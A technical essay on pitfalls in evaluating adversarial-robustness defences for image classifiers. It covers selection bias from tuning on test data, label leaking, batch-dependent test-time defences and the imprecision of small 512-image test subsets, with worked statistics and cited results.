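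| Settings tried | Bound, in standard errors | Exact average, in standard errors | Excess on 1,000 images | Excess on 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 5.1 points | 1.6 points |

The excess grows very slowly with the number of settings tried, so it depends more on the size of the test set. It is also almost always positive, because the best of 20 scores falls below the true value only if all 20 do, which happens about once in a million searches.

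In practice, settings are rarely equally good. If one is ten points better than the rest, it will score highest whichever test examples are drawn, and its score will be nearly unbiased. Selection bias is worst when no setting is better than the others, because then luck alone decides which scores highest. The bias also distorts comparisons between defences. A defence tuned over 20 settings will seem to beat an equally good rival, tested at one setting, by three points.

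### Settings that make the same mistakes

The bound does not assume independence, so it also covers settings whose errors are correlated, although the actual excess is then smaller. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, all the scores rise together, which doesn't change which setting scores highest. The excess from picking the highest score comes only from chance errors that differ between settings. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

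The correlation can be worked out from how often two settings agree, in the sense of being both right or both wrong on an image. For two settings of accuracy p that agree on a share η of images,

1 − ρ = (1 − η) / ( 2p(1 − p) )

If the 20 settings above agree pairwise on 95% of the images, ρ is 0.9 and the expected excess falls from 3 points to 0.9 points. Thresholds are an extreme case because there are infinitely many, but neighbouring ones give the same decision on nearly every image. Searching over every possible threshold inflates the detection rate on 1,000 attacked images by at most about two points on average, less than the 3 points expected from 20 independent settings.

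*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured agreement among 66 ImageNet classifiers. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. At their average accuracy of 75.6%, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut selection bias by roughly a third. The paper also compared 20 networks from an automated design search on CIFAR-10. These agreed on 97.5% of images, but they were 96.8% accurate, so independent errors would have produced 93.8% agreement. The reduction in selection bias is again only about a third.

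All these calculations assume that the developer fixes the list of settings before seeing any scores. In practice, developers use one score to choose the next attempt. Mania and colleagues explain that the worst-case error then grows from the order of √(ln k / n) to √(k/n), which for 100 attempts on 10,000 images means about ten points instead of two. A developer could produce such an error by scoring many nearly random classifiers, keeping those that happen to do well and combining their votes, so that their small advantages on those particular images add up. Few people would tune a defence like this on purpose, and experiments are needed to show whether ordinary research comes near the worst case.

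### Checkpoints in adversarial training

Choosing a checkpoint matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models on test images peaks early and then declines, while their robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The paper calls this robust overfitting. One CIFAR-10 model reached 56.8% robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, but ended training at 48.6%. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, further training lowered a public model's robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

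*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is more severe at larger perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255, so the choice of checkpoint matters a good deal at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

Most of the eight-point drop between the peak and the end of training on CIFAR-10 reflects a real loss of robustness, so a developer is right to prefer the earlier checkpoint. Selection bias is only the part of that checkpoint's score that would vanish on new images. To estimate this part, Rice and colleagues withheld 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

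The leak therefore improved the reported result by about 0.2 points in this experiment, and perhaps less, since 10,000 test images should also identify a good checkpoint slightly more reliably than 1,000 validation images. The figure comes from one training run, so it is only a rough guide. But a small effect fits the theory, because the test set is large, the checkpoints come from the same run and share most of their errors, and only a few near the peak could plausibly be selected.

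Choosing a checkpoint by its test score for only one of the methods being compared distorted results far more. TRADES, a training method that balances clean against robust accuracy, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers saw as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on an early checkpoint with the best test performance. Plain adversarial training had been scored at a late checkpoint, which created the apparent advance. In their own run, TRADES fell from 55.9% at its best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% when they used the same network and 20-step attack and also chose its checkpoint on test data.

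Reporting both the best and the last checkpoint makes such a mismatch visible. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives results for the checkpoint that does best on held-out validation images and for the last one. Its proposed training method, BETA-AT, is about as robust as its rivals at the best checkpoint and well ahead of them at the last, because its robustness does not decline late in training.

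Other recent work also avoids using test images to choose a checkpoint. Jung and Szyller select the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images, and they do not use the new measures their paper studies to make that choice. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD results on validation images to decide when to stop training and then evaluates the finished model with AutoAttack.

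### A whole field using one test set

Even if a developer looks at the test scores only once, the field as a whole has looked at them thousands of times and selects methods by them. Researchers report improvements on the CIFAR-10 test images, build on the methods that scored well and drop those that scored badly. Croce and colleagues suggest that some attacks may similarly have overfitted already to two much-attacked models. One of these is a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, who keep a separate leaderboard of attacks on it. The best and second-best attacks on that leaderboard differed by only 0.03 percentage points.

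The direct way to measure the damage is to collect a new test set by the original procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of networks. They extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same collection as the originals and matched the mix of keywords within each class, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs from Flickr and had crowdworkers check them under instructions like the original ones. In the 2019 paper, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

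Drops of this size look like proof of overfitting, but Recht and colleagues argue against that reading. They split the difference between old and new error into three parts: the effect of adapting models to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and chance. Chance can account for only about a point. To separate the other two, they compared models from different years. If the field had been fitting itself to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Instead, the fitted line for CIFAR-10 was

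new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

so each point gained on the old images brought about 1.7 points on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet was 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

A further experiment supports the explanation that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how often crowdworkers had matched the images to their classes. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points lower than on the original test set to 2.1 points higher, so a small change in how people pick images can produce the whole drop.

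Recht and colleagues point out that the slope cannot rule out every form of overfitting. If reusing the test set had raised all scores by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Detecting this would require new images from exactly the same distribution as the old ones, and nobody had set any aside.

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, tried to do without new images. Their method shifts each correctly classified test image by up to five pixels in search of a position where the classifier errs, and leaves misclassified images alone. Counting the resulting errors directly would overstate the error rate, so each error gets a weight

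h(x) = 1 / (1 + n(x))

where n(x) is the number of neighbouring images that the procedure would move to x. With these weights, the adversarial estimate and the ordinary test error have the same expected value, provided that the model is independent of the test images and that a small shift changes neither an image's class nor how likely such an image is to occur. If the model has overfitted, its ordinary error should be too low, while the weighted estimate, which relies partly on images the model has never met, should be less affected. A large gap between the two is therefore evidence of overfitting.

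As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the method to the 1.27 million ImageNet training images, to which the model had certainly been fitted, and it rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. They found no evidence of dependence on the test images. A small p-value would be evidence against independence, but the p-value was 0.96 for the network VGG16 and 1 for ResNet50, even after they combined 120 separately trained copies.

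This null result is weak evidence, much weaker than the replicated test sets. With samples as small as the test set, the method could not detect even overfitting to the training images, so it would probably have missed a much subtler dependence on the test images. The method also does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the objects are centred and a shifted image is no longer typical.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the replicated CIFAR-10 images and found a clear positive correlation with the scores on the original images. Models that rank high on the original images therefore tend to rank high on the new ones, but the correlation, like the slope, would be the same if every original score were inflated by the same amount. The standard benchmarks also have at least 10,000 images, so results from them don't show that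 developers can safely tune and score a detector on the same 1,000 images.

### When test images return as training data

Findings that choosing settings by their test scores has only a mild effect do not apply to training on the test set. Choosing one of 20 settings can pass on at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the test set, whereas retraining on test images can pass on their labels and much of their content.

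In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) audited 30 software-engineering papers that propose ways to test neural networks. Such methods usually alter existing images, called seeds, to provoke errors, and some then retrain the network on the altered images to repair it. Of the 30 papers, 21 did no retraining, so leakage was not an issue for them. Seven of the other nine evaluated the repaired network on the seeds that had produced its new training data, and two kept part of the test set apart. Ghamizi and colleagues recommend taking seeds from the training set and using the test set only for evaluation, which none of the nine did.

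They then measured the effect on publicly available robust models, using AutoAttack and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. One model had a robust accuracy of 59.5% before the repair. They retrained it on images chosen by neuron coverage, a measure of how many of a network's units a set of inputs activates. Its robust accuracy fell to 50.4% without leakage but rose to 62.7% with it, so the leak made a harmful repair look like an improvement.

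The inflation varied widely between models and selection methods. An undefended network gained only 1.3 points from the leak in one case, while a robust model gained 38.6 points in another and reached 96.2%, more than twenty points above the best model on RobustBench. These gains come from training on test images, which inflates scores far more than using them to pick a threshold or a checkpoint.

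### Keeping the choice away from the scoring images

The simplest remedy is to make every choice on a validation split instead of the test images. Arp and colleagues recommend separating the test data early and storing them apart until the final evaluation. They consider strict separation enough to solve the problem for thresholds and other settings.

Taking the validation images from the training set leaves slightly less data for training, 2% less in the experiment by Rice and colleagues. A developer who starts from a public classifier may have no unused training images left and must divide the test set instead. Using 1,000 of 10,000 test images for validation raises the standard error of a 50% score from 0.50 to 0.53 points, which is negligible. The increase is larger if the attack is so slow that the developer can run it on only 1,000 images. Splitting those evenly raises the standard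 error from 1.6 to 2.2 points, but removes the expected bias of up to three points that a search over 20 settings would introduce.

A developer who uses a small validation set will often choose the wrong setting, but little is lost, because two settings that are hard to tell apart on 500 images are usually close in quality. The test score will still be an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting.

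Nested cross-validation avoids setting images aside permanently. With 1,000 images split into five equal parts, the developer chooses a setting by cross-validation within four parts (800 images), scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The final score uses every image, and each image's contribution comes from a setting chosen without that image.

Nested cross-validation saves data but takes more computing. With 20 settings and five folds at both the inner and outer levels, a detector needs 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 fits, plus five to refit the winners. This is easy for logistic regression but infeasible for adversarial training. The outer rounds may also choose different settings, so the result describes the procedure of choosing and fitting, not any single detector that someone could deploy.

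If settings are fixed in advance, no data has to be set aside for comparing them. A developer can carry them over from another dataset, or set a threshold by a rule, such as the value that 1% of natural validation images exceed. These settings may suit the new task badly, and any copied from an earlier paper on the same benchmark may also carry over that paper's selection bias. If the settings were already chosen on the test set, publishing the score of every setting tried at least lets readers estimate the inflation from the number and spread of the scores.

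None of these remedies protects against choosing the setting on which the attack happens to work worst. Suppose 20 noise levels are equally robust, but PGD overstates their robustness by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The setting with the best PGD score will look about 5.6 points more robust than the average one, and it will look just as good on fresh images because the error comes from the attack. Only a stronger attack on the chosen setting can expose this, preferably one designed for that setting after the developer has chosen it.

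## Defences that draw on test data when they predict

A developer who fixes every setting in advance and keeps the test images apart until the end can still report too high a figure, because the evaluation may pass information to the defence when it predicts. The evaluator usually computes the attack from the correct label, so the change to the image can contain information about that label. Some defences also classify each image using the others in its batch, the group of images that a model processes together, and a benchmark's batches can be unusually helpful.

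### How an attack can reveal the label

FGSM, the one-step attack, changes an image by

δ = ε · sign ∇L(f(x), y)

so the change depends on the label y. A linear classifier with two classes shows what can follow. Let its score be w·x + b, let y be +1 or −1, and use the standard logistic loss. The gradient is then −y·w times a positive number, and the attack adds −ε·y·sign(w). This is one of two fixed patterns, each the negative of the other, and the label alone decides which. A second model that has learned to recognise the two patterns can get the label from the change and ignore the photograph.

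Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this effect in a large network. They trained it on a mixture of natural and FGSM-attacked ImageNet images, then tested it with FGSM on 50,000 other images. It classified 76.6% of the clean images correctly, but 86.2% of the attacked ones at a budget of 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255. They named the effect label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the model classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't.

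The effect did not appear when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and at most 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also vanished under iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps produce a less predictable change. In an older MNIST classifier, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. These were too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused, so nobody had noticed the leaking.

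Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones reveals leaked labels, but leaked labels can also inflate accuracy on attacked images without raising it above clean accuracy. If Kurakin and colleagues had counted an image as robust only when the network classified both its clean and attacked versions correctly, the result could not have exceeded 76.6%, but the attacked images would still have been too easy to classify.

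They recommend replacing the true label with the model's own prediction, so that the change contains only information the model could compute from the clean image. However, if the model misclassifies the clean image, the attack pushes it away from a wrong class and may move it into the right one. Evaluators can avoid this by counting misclassified images as failures without attacking them.

### False wins on images the model already got wrong

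Ten years later, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, described a leak that requires no training on attacked images. They studied defences for CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and short texts into lists of numbers, called features, and gives an image the class whose description has the closest features. Two of these defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP, leave CLIP unchanged and correct the image's feature f. They average the features of several noisy copies to get an anchor a, then replace f with

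f + α(a − f)

If α is greater than 1, the correction goes past the anchor. AOM corrects every image, while Defend-CLIP corrects only those whose features respond suspiciously to noise.

The evaluator attacks undefended CLIP using the true label, then applies the correction. Suppose the feature is a single number that is positive when the image is classified correctly. A misclassified image starts at −1, and the attack pushes it to −3. Suppose also that averaging over noise exactly undoes the attack, so the anchor lies at −1. With α = 2, the correction moves the feature four units, to +1, and the image counts as a success. Without the attack, the feature and the anchor would both lie at −1, and the image would stay misclassified.

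Now take ten images, of which CLIP gets seven right. The evaluator attacks all ten and applies the defence:

| CLIP's answer before the attack | Images | Correct after attack and correction | Counted by the leakage-free protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 (70%) | 5 (50%) |

The defence restored five predictions, but it gets credit for seven under the usual count. If the correction had also moved the last misclassified image into its correct class, the reported accuracy would have been 80%, above CLIP's clean accuracy of 70%.

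The leakage-free protocol of Malik and colleagues attacks only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. The others go through the defence without being attacked, and nearly all of them stay misclassified. In a control experiment, the correction alone fixed only a handful of misclassified images, whereas attacking the same images first produced tens of thousands of false wins in a pool of 142,606 test images. The false wins therefore depend on the attack, but they may not depend on its use of the true label, because any large push followed by an excessive correction might have a similar effect. Repeating the attack on the same images with a randomly chosen class in place of the true label would help to settle this.

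At Defend-CLIP's published settings, the leak raised measured robust accuracy by 3.7 points at a budget of 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. It added 2.3 points at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255, where the fixed noise level is too low to reverse the attack. Stronger corrections made the leak far larger, and one setting reached 85.3% accuracy under attack, although CLIP's clean accuracy is 66.5%. The leak can also lead to a bad choice of settings, because a developer who tuned α with the usual count would always have picked the largest value tried.

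The new protocol still counts some false wins because it checks the clean prediction of undefended CLIP, not the defended model. On CIFAR-10, AOM scores 55.10% on clean images but 72.66% under attack at 1/255, so at least 17% of the images count as robust even though AOM misclassifies their clean versions.

Malik and colleagues propose ReACT-CLIP, whose accuracy under attack averages 58.47% over 12 datasets at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 61.04% at 4/255 and 59.83% at 16/255. They attribute the lower accuracy at 1/255 to the difficulty of recognising weak attacks. But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also use the 1/255 attack, so robust accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed 58.47%. It may be much lower, because all these attacks were computed against CLIP without the defence.

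### Predictions that depend on the rest of the batch

An ordinary classifier gives an image the same label whatever else is in the batch. If a defence uses the whole batch X, its prediction for image xᵢ is f(xᵢ; X), which can change with the other images. Its robust accuracy is therefore undefined until the evaluator states how batches are formed and how many images in each batch the attacker controls.

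Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, proposed such a defence, called dent. For each batch of 128 images, it adjusts a few of the classifier's parameters to make the predictions more confident, then resets them. A stronger version, dent+, adjusts the parameters separately for each image but links the images through a shared objective, which it minimises:

(1/b) · Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄)

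Here b is the batch size, pᵢ is the vector of predicted class probabilities for image i, p̄ is the average of these vectors over the batch, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours confident predictions, and the second favours predictions spread evenly over the classes. An even spread suits CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, but would be wrong for a user who uploads 128 photographs of one dog.

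Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested how much the mix of classes in a batch matters. They attacked up to 256 images at a time and sorted them by label before sending them to dent+, so that a batch of 128 would contain only about half of the ten classes. With the images sorted, all seven classifiers they tested were less robust with dent+ than without it, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. In the original order, six of the seven were more robust with dent+, by up to 2.4 points.

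The share of attacked images matters because a batch can reveal an attack that no single image would. Suppose an attack shifts some value inside the network by 0.3 standard deviations. In one image, natural variation hides this shift. In the average of 128 attacked images, the shift is still 0.3, but natural variation shrinks to 1/√128, or about 0.09 standard deviations, less than a third of the shift. If the attacker controls only one of the 128 images, the average moves by about 0.002 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues tested mixed batches, including some with one attacked image among 15 natural ones, and reported that dent still improved on adversarial training alone. However, the later re-evaluation of dent+ suggests that the attacks in these tests may have been too weak.

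Batch size affects accuracy even on clean images. Dent's accuracy fell rapidly as batches shrank below ten images when it recomputed the network's normalisation statistics (the means and variances used to rescale its inner values) from the test batch. It kept its accuracy at all batch sizes when it used the statistics stored from training. Wang and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a natural source of small batches, but consecutive video frames tend to show the same objects, so their class mix would also differ from the benchmark's. Readers also need to know the batch size and class mix to interpret results for the defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which computes class prototypes partly from its predictions for the current batch.

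### Adaptive defences compared with their static models

Dent is an adaptive test-time defence. These defences run an optimisation on the image or the model before each prediction. Many are built around a classifier that is already robust, so the adaptation may contribute nothing to a high score. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 and compared each with its underlying static model. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in ℓ∞ unless the table gives another.

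| What the defence does when it predicts | Reported | Re-measured | Static model alone | Computing time against static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's inner outputs (budget 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Pushes the image away from all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
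| Alters the image until two variants of it get similar outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step towards images a second network rates as clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Takes several such steps | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrasts the image with others in the batch | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Purifies the image with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

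Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% in the second row when they repeated the original attack. The defence's own paper had reported 50%.

Five of the nine static models were already robust, and adaptation improved none of them. Four of these five scored lower with adaptation, but most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a loss of one or two points is weak evidence of harm. The other four static models had little or no robustness. The largest gain among them was from 0% to 33.7%, which was still much less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.

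The fourth row shows how a score can rise without any gain in robustness. That defence changes the image to strengthen whatever the classifier predicted first, so it almost never changes the decision, but it flattens the loss that gradient attacks follow. An attack that used only the predicted label reduced both the defended and undefended models to 66.6% accuracy.

Several of the original evaluations attacked the static model and then ran the full defence on the resulting images. This can be a useful test, but by default AutoAttack returns the original image when the attack fails or the model was already wrong. For the defence in the first row, more than half of the images were therefore unaltered, and the defence scored 60.9%. Its score fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used the most damaging change found for every image, whether or not that change had fooled the static model.

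The defence that contrasts each image with others also depended on how the evaluators built the batch. Its released code took the comparison images from the same attacked batch. Under attacks transferred from the static model, Croce and colleagues measured an accuracy of 63.9% for the defence and 59.4% for the static model. They then wrote a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. This version did not improve on the static model under transferred attacks. An attack on the full original defence had already removed the gain, reducing accuracy to 58.4%.

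Chen and colleagues reached similar conclusions about defences that learn from test inputs. Applied to a widely used robust classifier, dent+ scored 80.1% when they ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting model. It scored only 58.4% on PGD images that they computed on the static model and chose because they produced confident errors. The static model alone scored 57.3%. They also tested runtime masking and cleansing, which retrains the model on stored images similar to each new input. It keeps these changes, so each prediction also depends on earlier inputs. Applied to an undefended network, it scored 94.2% on AutoAttack images. Its score fell to 8.0% when they repeatedly simulated the adaptation and attacked all the resulting models together.

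In a more encouraging experiment of their own, they retrained a CIFAR-10 model adversarially after the attacked images had arrived, which raised robust accuracy from 45.29% to 54.12% under the strongest attack they tried. They attribute the gain to fresh random choices that the attacker could not know, so the result does not show that the test images themselves helped. The method also requires a full round of adversarial training for each set of inputs.

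### What a deployed defence could really use

A deployed defence may use any unlabelled input available when it makes a prediction. It can purify an image, add noise to it or adapt to that image alone, as long as the evaluator attacks the whole procedure. It can also use other images waiting in the queue, and Wang and colleagues point out that cloud services already process inputs in batches for efficiency. If the defence does this, the test batches should match the expected queue in size, class mix and share of attacked images. If one person can submit several requests, the attacker should also control several images in a batch.

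Defences that draw on test data can also benefit from conditions that exist only in a benchmark. A deployed service cannot count on evenly mixed classes or on batches in which every image is attacked, and it cannot wait for all its inputs to arrive before answering the first request. An attacker would also have little reason to alter an image that the model already gets wrong. Attackers can realistically use the true label to compute an attack, because they can see what their image shows, but they would not submit a change that helps the model classify it correctly.

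An evaluator can measure how much a defence depends on the other images in a batch by classifying each attacked image three times (alone, with natural images, and with attacked images of its own class) and reporting the accuracy for each condition.

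## Testing on a small sample of images

Defences that do extra work for every prediction take a lot of computation to test, because the attacker has to repeat that work at every step of the attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purification defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into images in many small steps. On one graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds with DiffPure and 0.055 seconds without it.

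Evaluators of such defences now often run 200 steps of PGD and average 20 gradients at each step, so every image goes through the defence 4,000 times. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, timed DiffPure at 12.39 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32. If that is the time for one batch, 4,000 passes take about nine days for 512 images and six months for the full test set of 10,000, not counting the time to compute the gradients.

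Other evaluations that need a lot of computing time use even fewer images. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacks a diffusion-based purifier starting from 64 images, which took two A100 processors two days. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defends face recognition against edits that change a person's apparent age or pose. Its tests use 372 pairs of photographs because running all the attacks took roughly a day of processor time per model.

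An evaluator who cannot run the full test can use fewer images or a weaker attack. Using fewer images is safer, because the typical size of the resulting error is easy to calculate.

### The 512-image convention

Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on a fixed subset of 512 images drawn at random from the test set. They said they used a subset because adaptive attacks require a lot of computation. Statistical theory gives no particular reason to use 512 images, but they may have chosen that number because it is a power of two and splits evenly into batches of common sizes.

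Later papers used the same sample size, several of them citing earlier work. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used 512 images and cited DiffPure, as did *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024). *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) then cited Lee and Kim for the same choice. *ADBM* (2024) and *NAPPure* (2025) also used 512 images. Dou and colleagues (2026) drew 512 from each of their datasets, "following previous work". *NADD* (2026) did the same and repeated the claim that results on the subset and the whole test set do not differ significantly.

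Some recent papers use a different sample size. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) doubles the usual sample to 1,024 ImageNet images. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) uses 510 images from CIFAR-10 but only 100 from ImageNet.

### Did the 512 images represent the test set?

To justify using a 512-image subset, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on existing robust models with those images and compared the results with RobustBench's figures for the full test set. They report that the gap was below 1.5 percentage points for most models and that "the relative performances of different methods remain the same".

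The first statement is true. Of the 25 comparisons they list, 16 differ by less than 1.5 points. The other nine differ by more, and the largest gap is 3.0 points, for a model that scored 56.17% on the full test set and 59.18% on the subset. The second statement is wrong, because three pairs of models change places:

| Budget and network | Ahead on the full test set | Behind on the full test set |
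|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.75% (61.72% on the subset) | 60.04% (62.11% on the subset) |
| ℓ2, WideResNet-28-10 | 66.44% (66.41% on the subset) | 66.09% (67.77% on the subset) |
| ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 80.53% (79.88% on the subset) | 80.42% (80.86% on the subset) |

Neither the incorrect rankings nor the gaps of up to three points are surprising for a sample of 512 images. All three pairs were less than a point apart on the full test set. For a model with a robust accuracy of 62%, a random sample of 512 images would typically miss the full-test figure by about 2.1 points, and would land within 1.5 points of it only about half the time. The check therefore found roughly what chance predicts, which anyone could have calculated beforehand without running an attack.

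These 25 checks are also not independent, because many of the models were tested on the same images. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, ten of the eleven models scored higher on the subset, and the average increase over all eleven was 1.2 points. The images drawn were probably a little easier than usual, and a single draw like this is little evidence of how far off another draw would be.

A better argument for the procedure is that Nie and colleagues re-scored most rival models on the same 512 images as DiffPure. If those images are easy, they raise the rivals' scores too, and much of the advantage cancels out. But for one ImageNet network, DeiT-S, they compared DiffPure's 43.18% on the subset with a figure of 35.50% taken from the rival's own paper. The four ImageNet models they re-scored gained between 0.7 and 2.9 points on the subset, so part of the reported 7.68-point lead on DeiT-S could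 come from easier images.

DiffPure's smallest ImageNet lead looks weak even when the defences are compared on the same images. With a ResNet-50, DiffPure scored 40.93% and the best rival 37.89%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the three-point difference is only as large as its standard error. Results for individual images could strengthen the evidence, but the two percentages alone do not establish that DiffPure was ahead.

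### How precise a few hundred images are

Suppose a defence survives the attack on 70% of n randomly drawn images. The standard error of this survival rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of it. If the draw were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true survival rate.

The right value can mean two things, though. One is the share of all new images of the same kind that would survive the attack. The other is the share of the 10,000 test images that would survive if the evaluator attacked them all. A large sample has already covered much of the test set, so the error relative to the test set is smaller. With N test images in total, its standard error is

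√( (p(1 − p) / n) · (N − n) / (N − 1) )

which falls to zero when n reaches N. For a score of 70% on CIFAR-10, the two intervals are:

| Images attacked | Standard error for new images | 95% interval for new images | 95% interval for the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | ±9.0 points | ±8.9 points |
| 512 | 2.0 points | ±4.0 points | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points | ±2.7 points |
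| 2,500 | 0.9 points | ±1.8 points | ±1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±0.9 points | none |

The last column is the one to use for estimating where a defence would stand on RobustBench. The column before it is for claims about new photographs, which are uncertain by nearly a percentage point even with the full test set. These claims also assume that new photographs resemble those in the test set, and the lower accuracy on the replicated test sets of Recht and colleagues shows how much a small difference can matter.

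A small sample is enough to detect a large effect. An older purification defence, based on a different kind of generative model, had a reported robust accuracy of 54.90%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* used a stronger attack and reduced this to 6.08% (31 of 510 images). The drop is about twenty standard errors, even if the earlier figure also came from only 512 images. Attacking the other 9,490 images would not have changed the conclusion.

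Small effects are easier to judge when percentages are converted back into images. Shapira and colleagues used 156 pairs from the VGG-Face dataset, so each pair accounts for 0.64 percentage points. Under the strongest setting of their own attack, their training method raised one network's accuracy from 34.6% to 35.3%, a net gain of one pair. At that accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±7.5 points. The paper reports 95% intervals for its results, computed by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the tested pairs with replacement and measuring how much the score varies.

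For ordinary robust classifiers, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) may offer a way to estimate robust accuracy without attacking every test image. It uses the logit margin, the gap between a network's highest and second-highest raw outputs. In many robustly trained networks, images with a small margin are also the ones whose classification a small perturbation can change. The method attacks 500 random images and finds the margin threshold that best reproduces their robust accuracy. It then counts how many of the 10,000 test images the network classifies correctly with a margin above that threshold, which requires no further attacks.

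If the 500 images are unusually easy, their margins should also be large, so the threshold stays about right and the count over all 10,000 images corrects for the unrepresentative sample. The estimate still depends on the strength of the attack on the 500 images, because a weak attack would put the threshold too low. The method also assumes that images with smaller margins are more vulnerable, and an evaluator would have to check this before using the method on a purification defence, whose outputs vary from run to run.

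### Five runs on the same images

The plus-or-minus figure that papers on purification often give is usually the spread across repeated runs on the same images, though many readers will take it for the sampling error. Lee and Kim report the mean and standard deviation over five runs on one fixed subset of 512 images. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* does the same, and *ADBM* reports three runs with a standard deviation of about one point. These spreads measure how much the score varies with the randomness in the attack and the defence, not how much it would vary with other images.

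To separate the two, let qᵢ be the probability that image i survives one run, with average p over all images. If the outcomes for different images are independent within a run, the variance of a single run's score on n random images splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) / n = Var(qᵢ) / n + E[ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) ] / n

The first part comes from which images are drawn, since some are harder than others, and the second comes from randomness in the run. Repeating the run on the same images reveals only the second part. If the defence and the attack were both deterministic, five runs would agree exactly and the paper would report ±0.00, however few images it had used.

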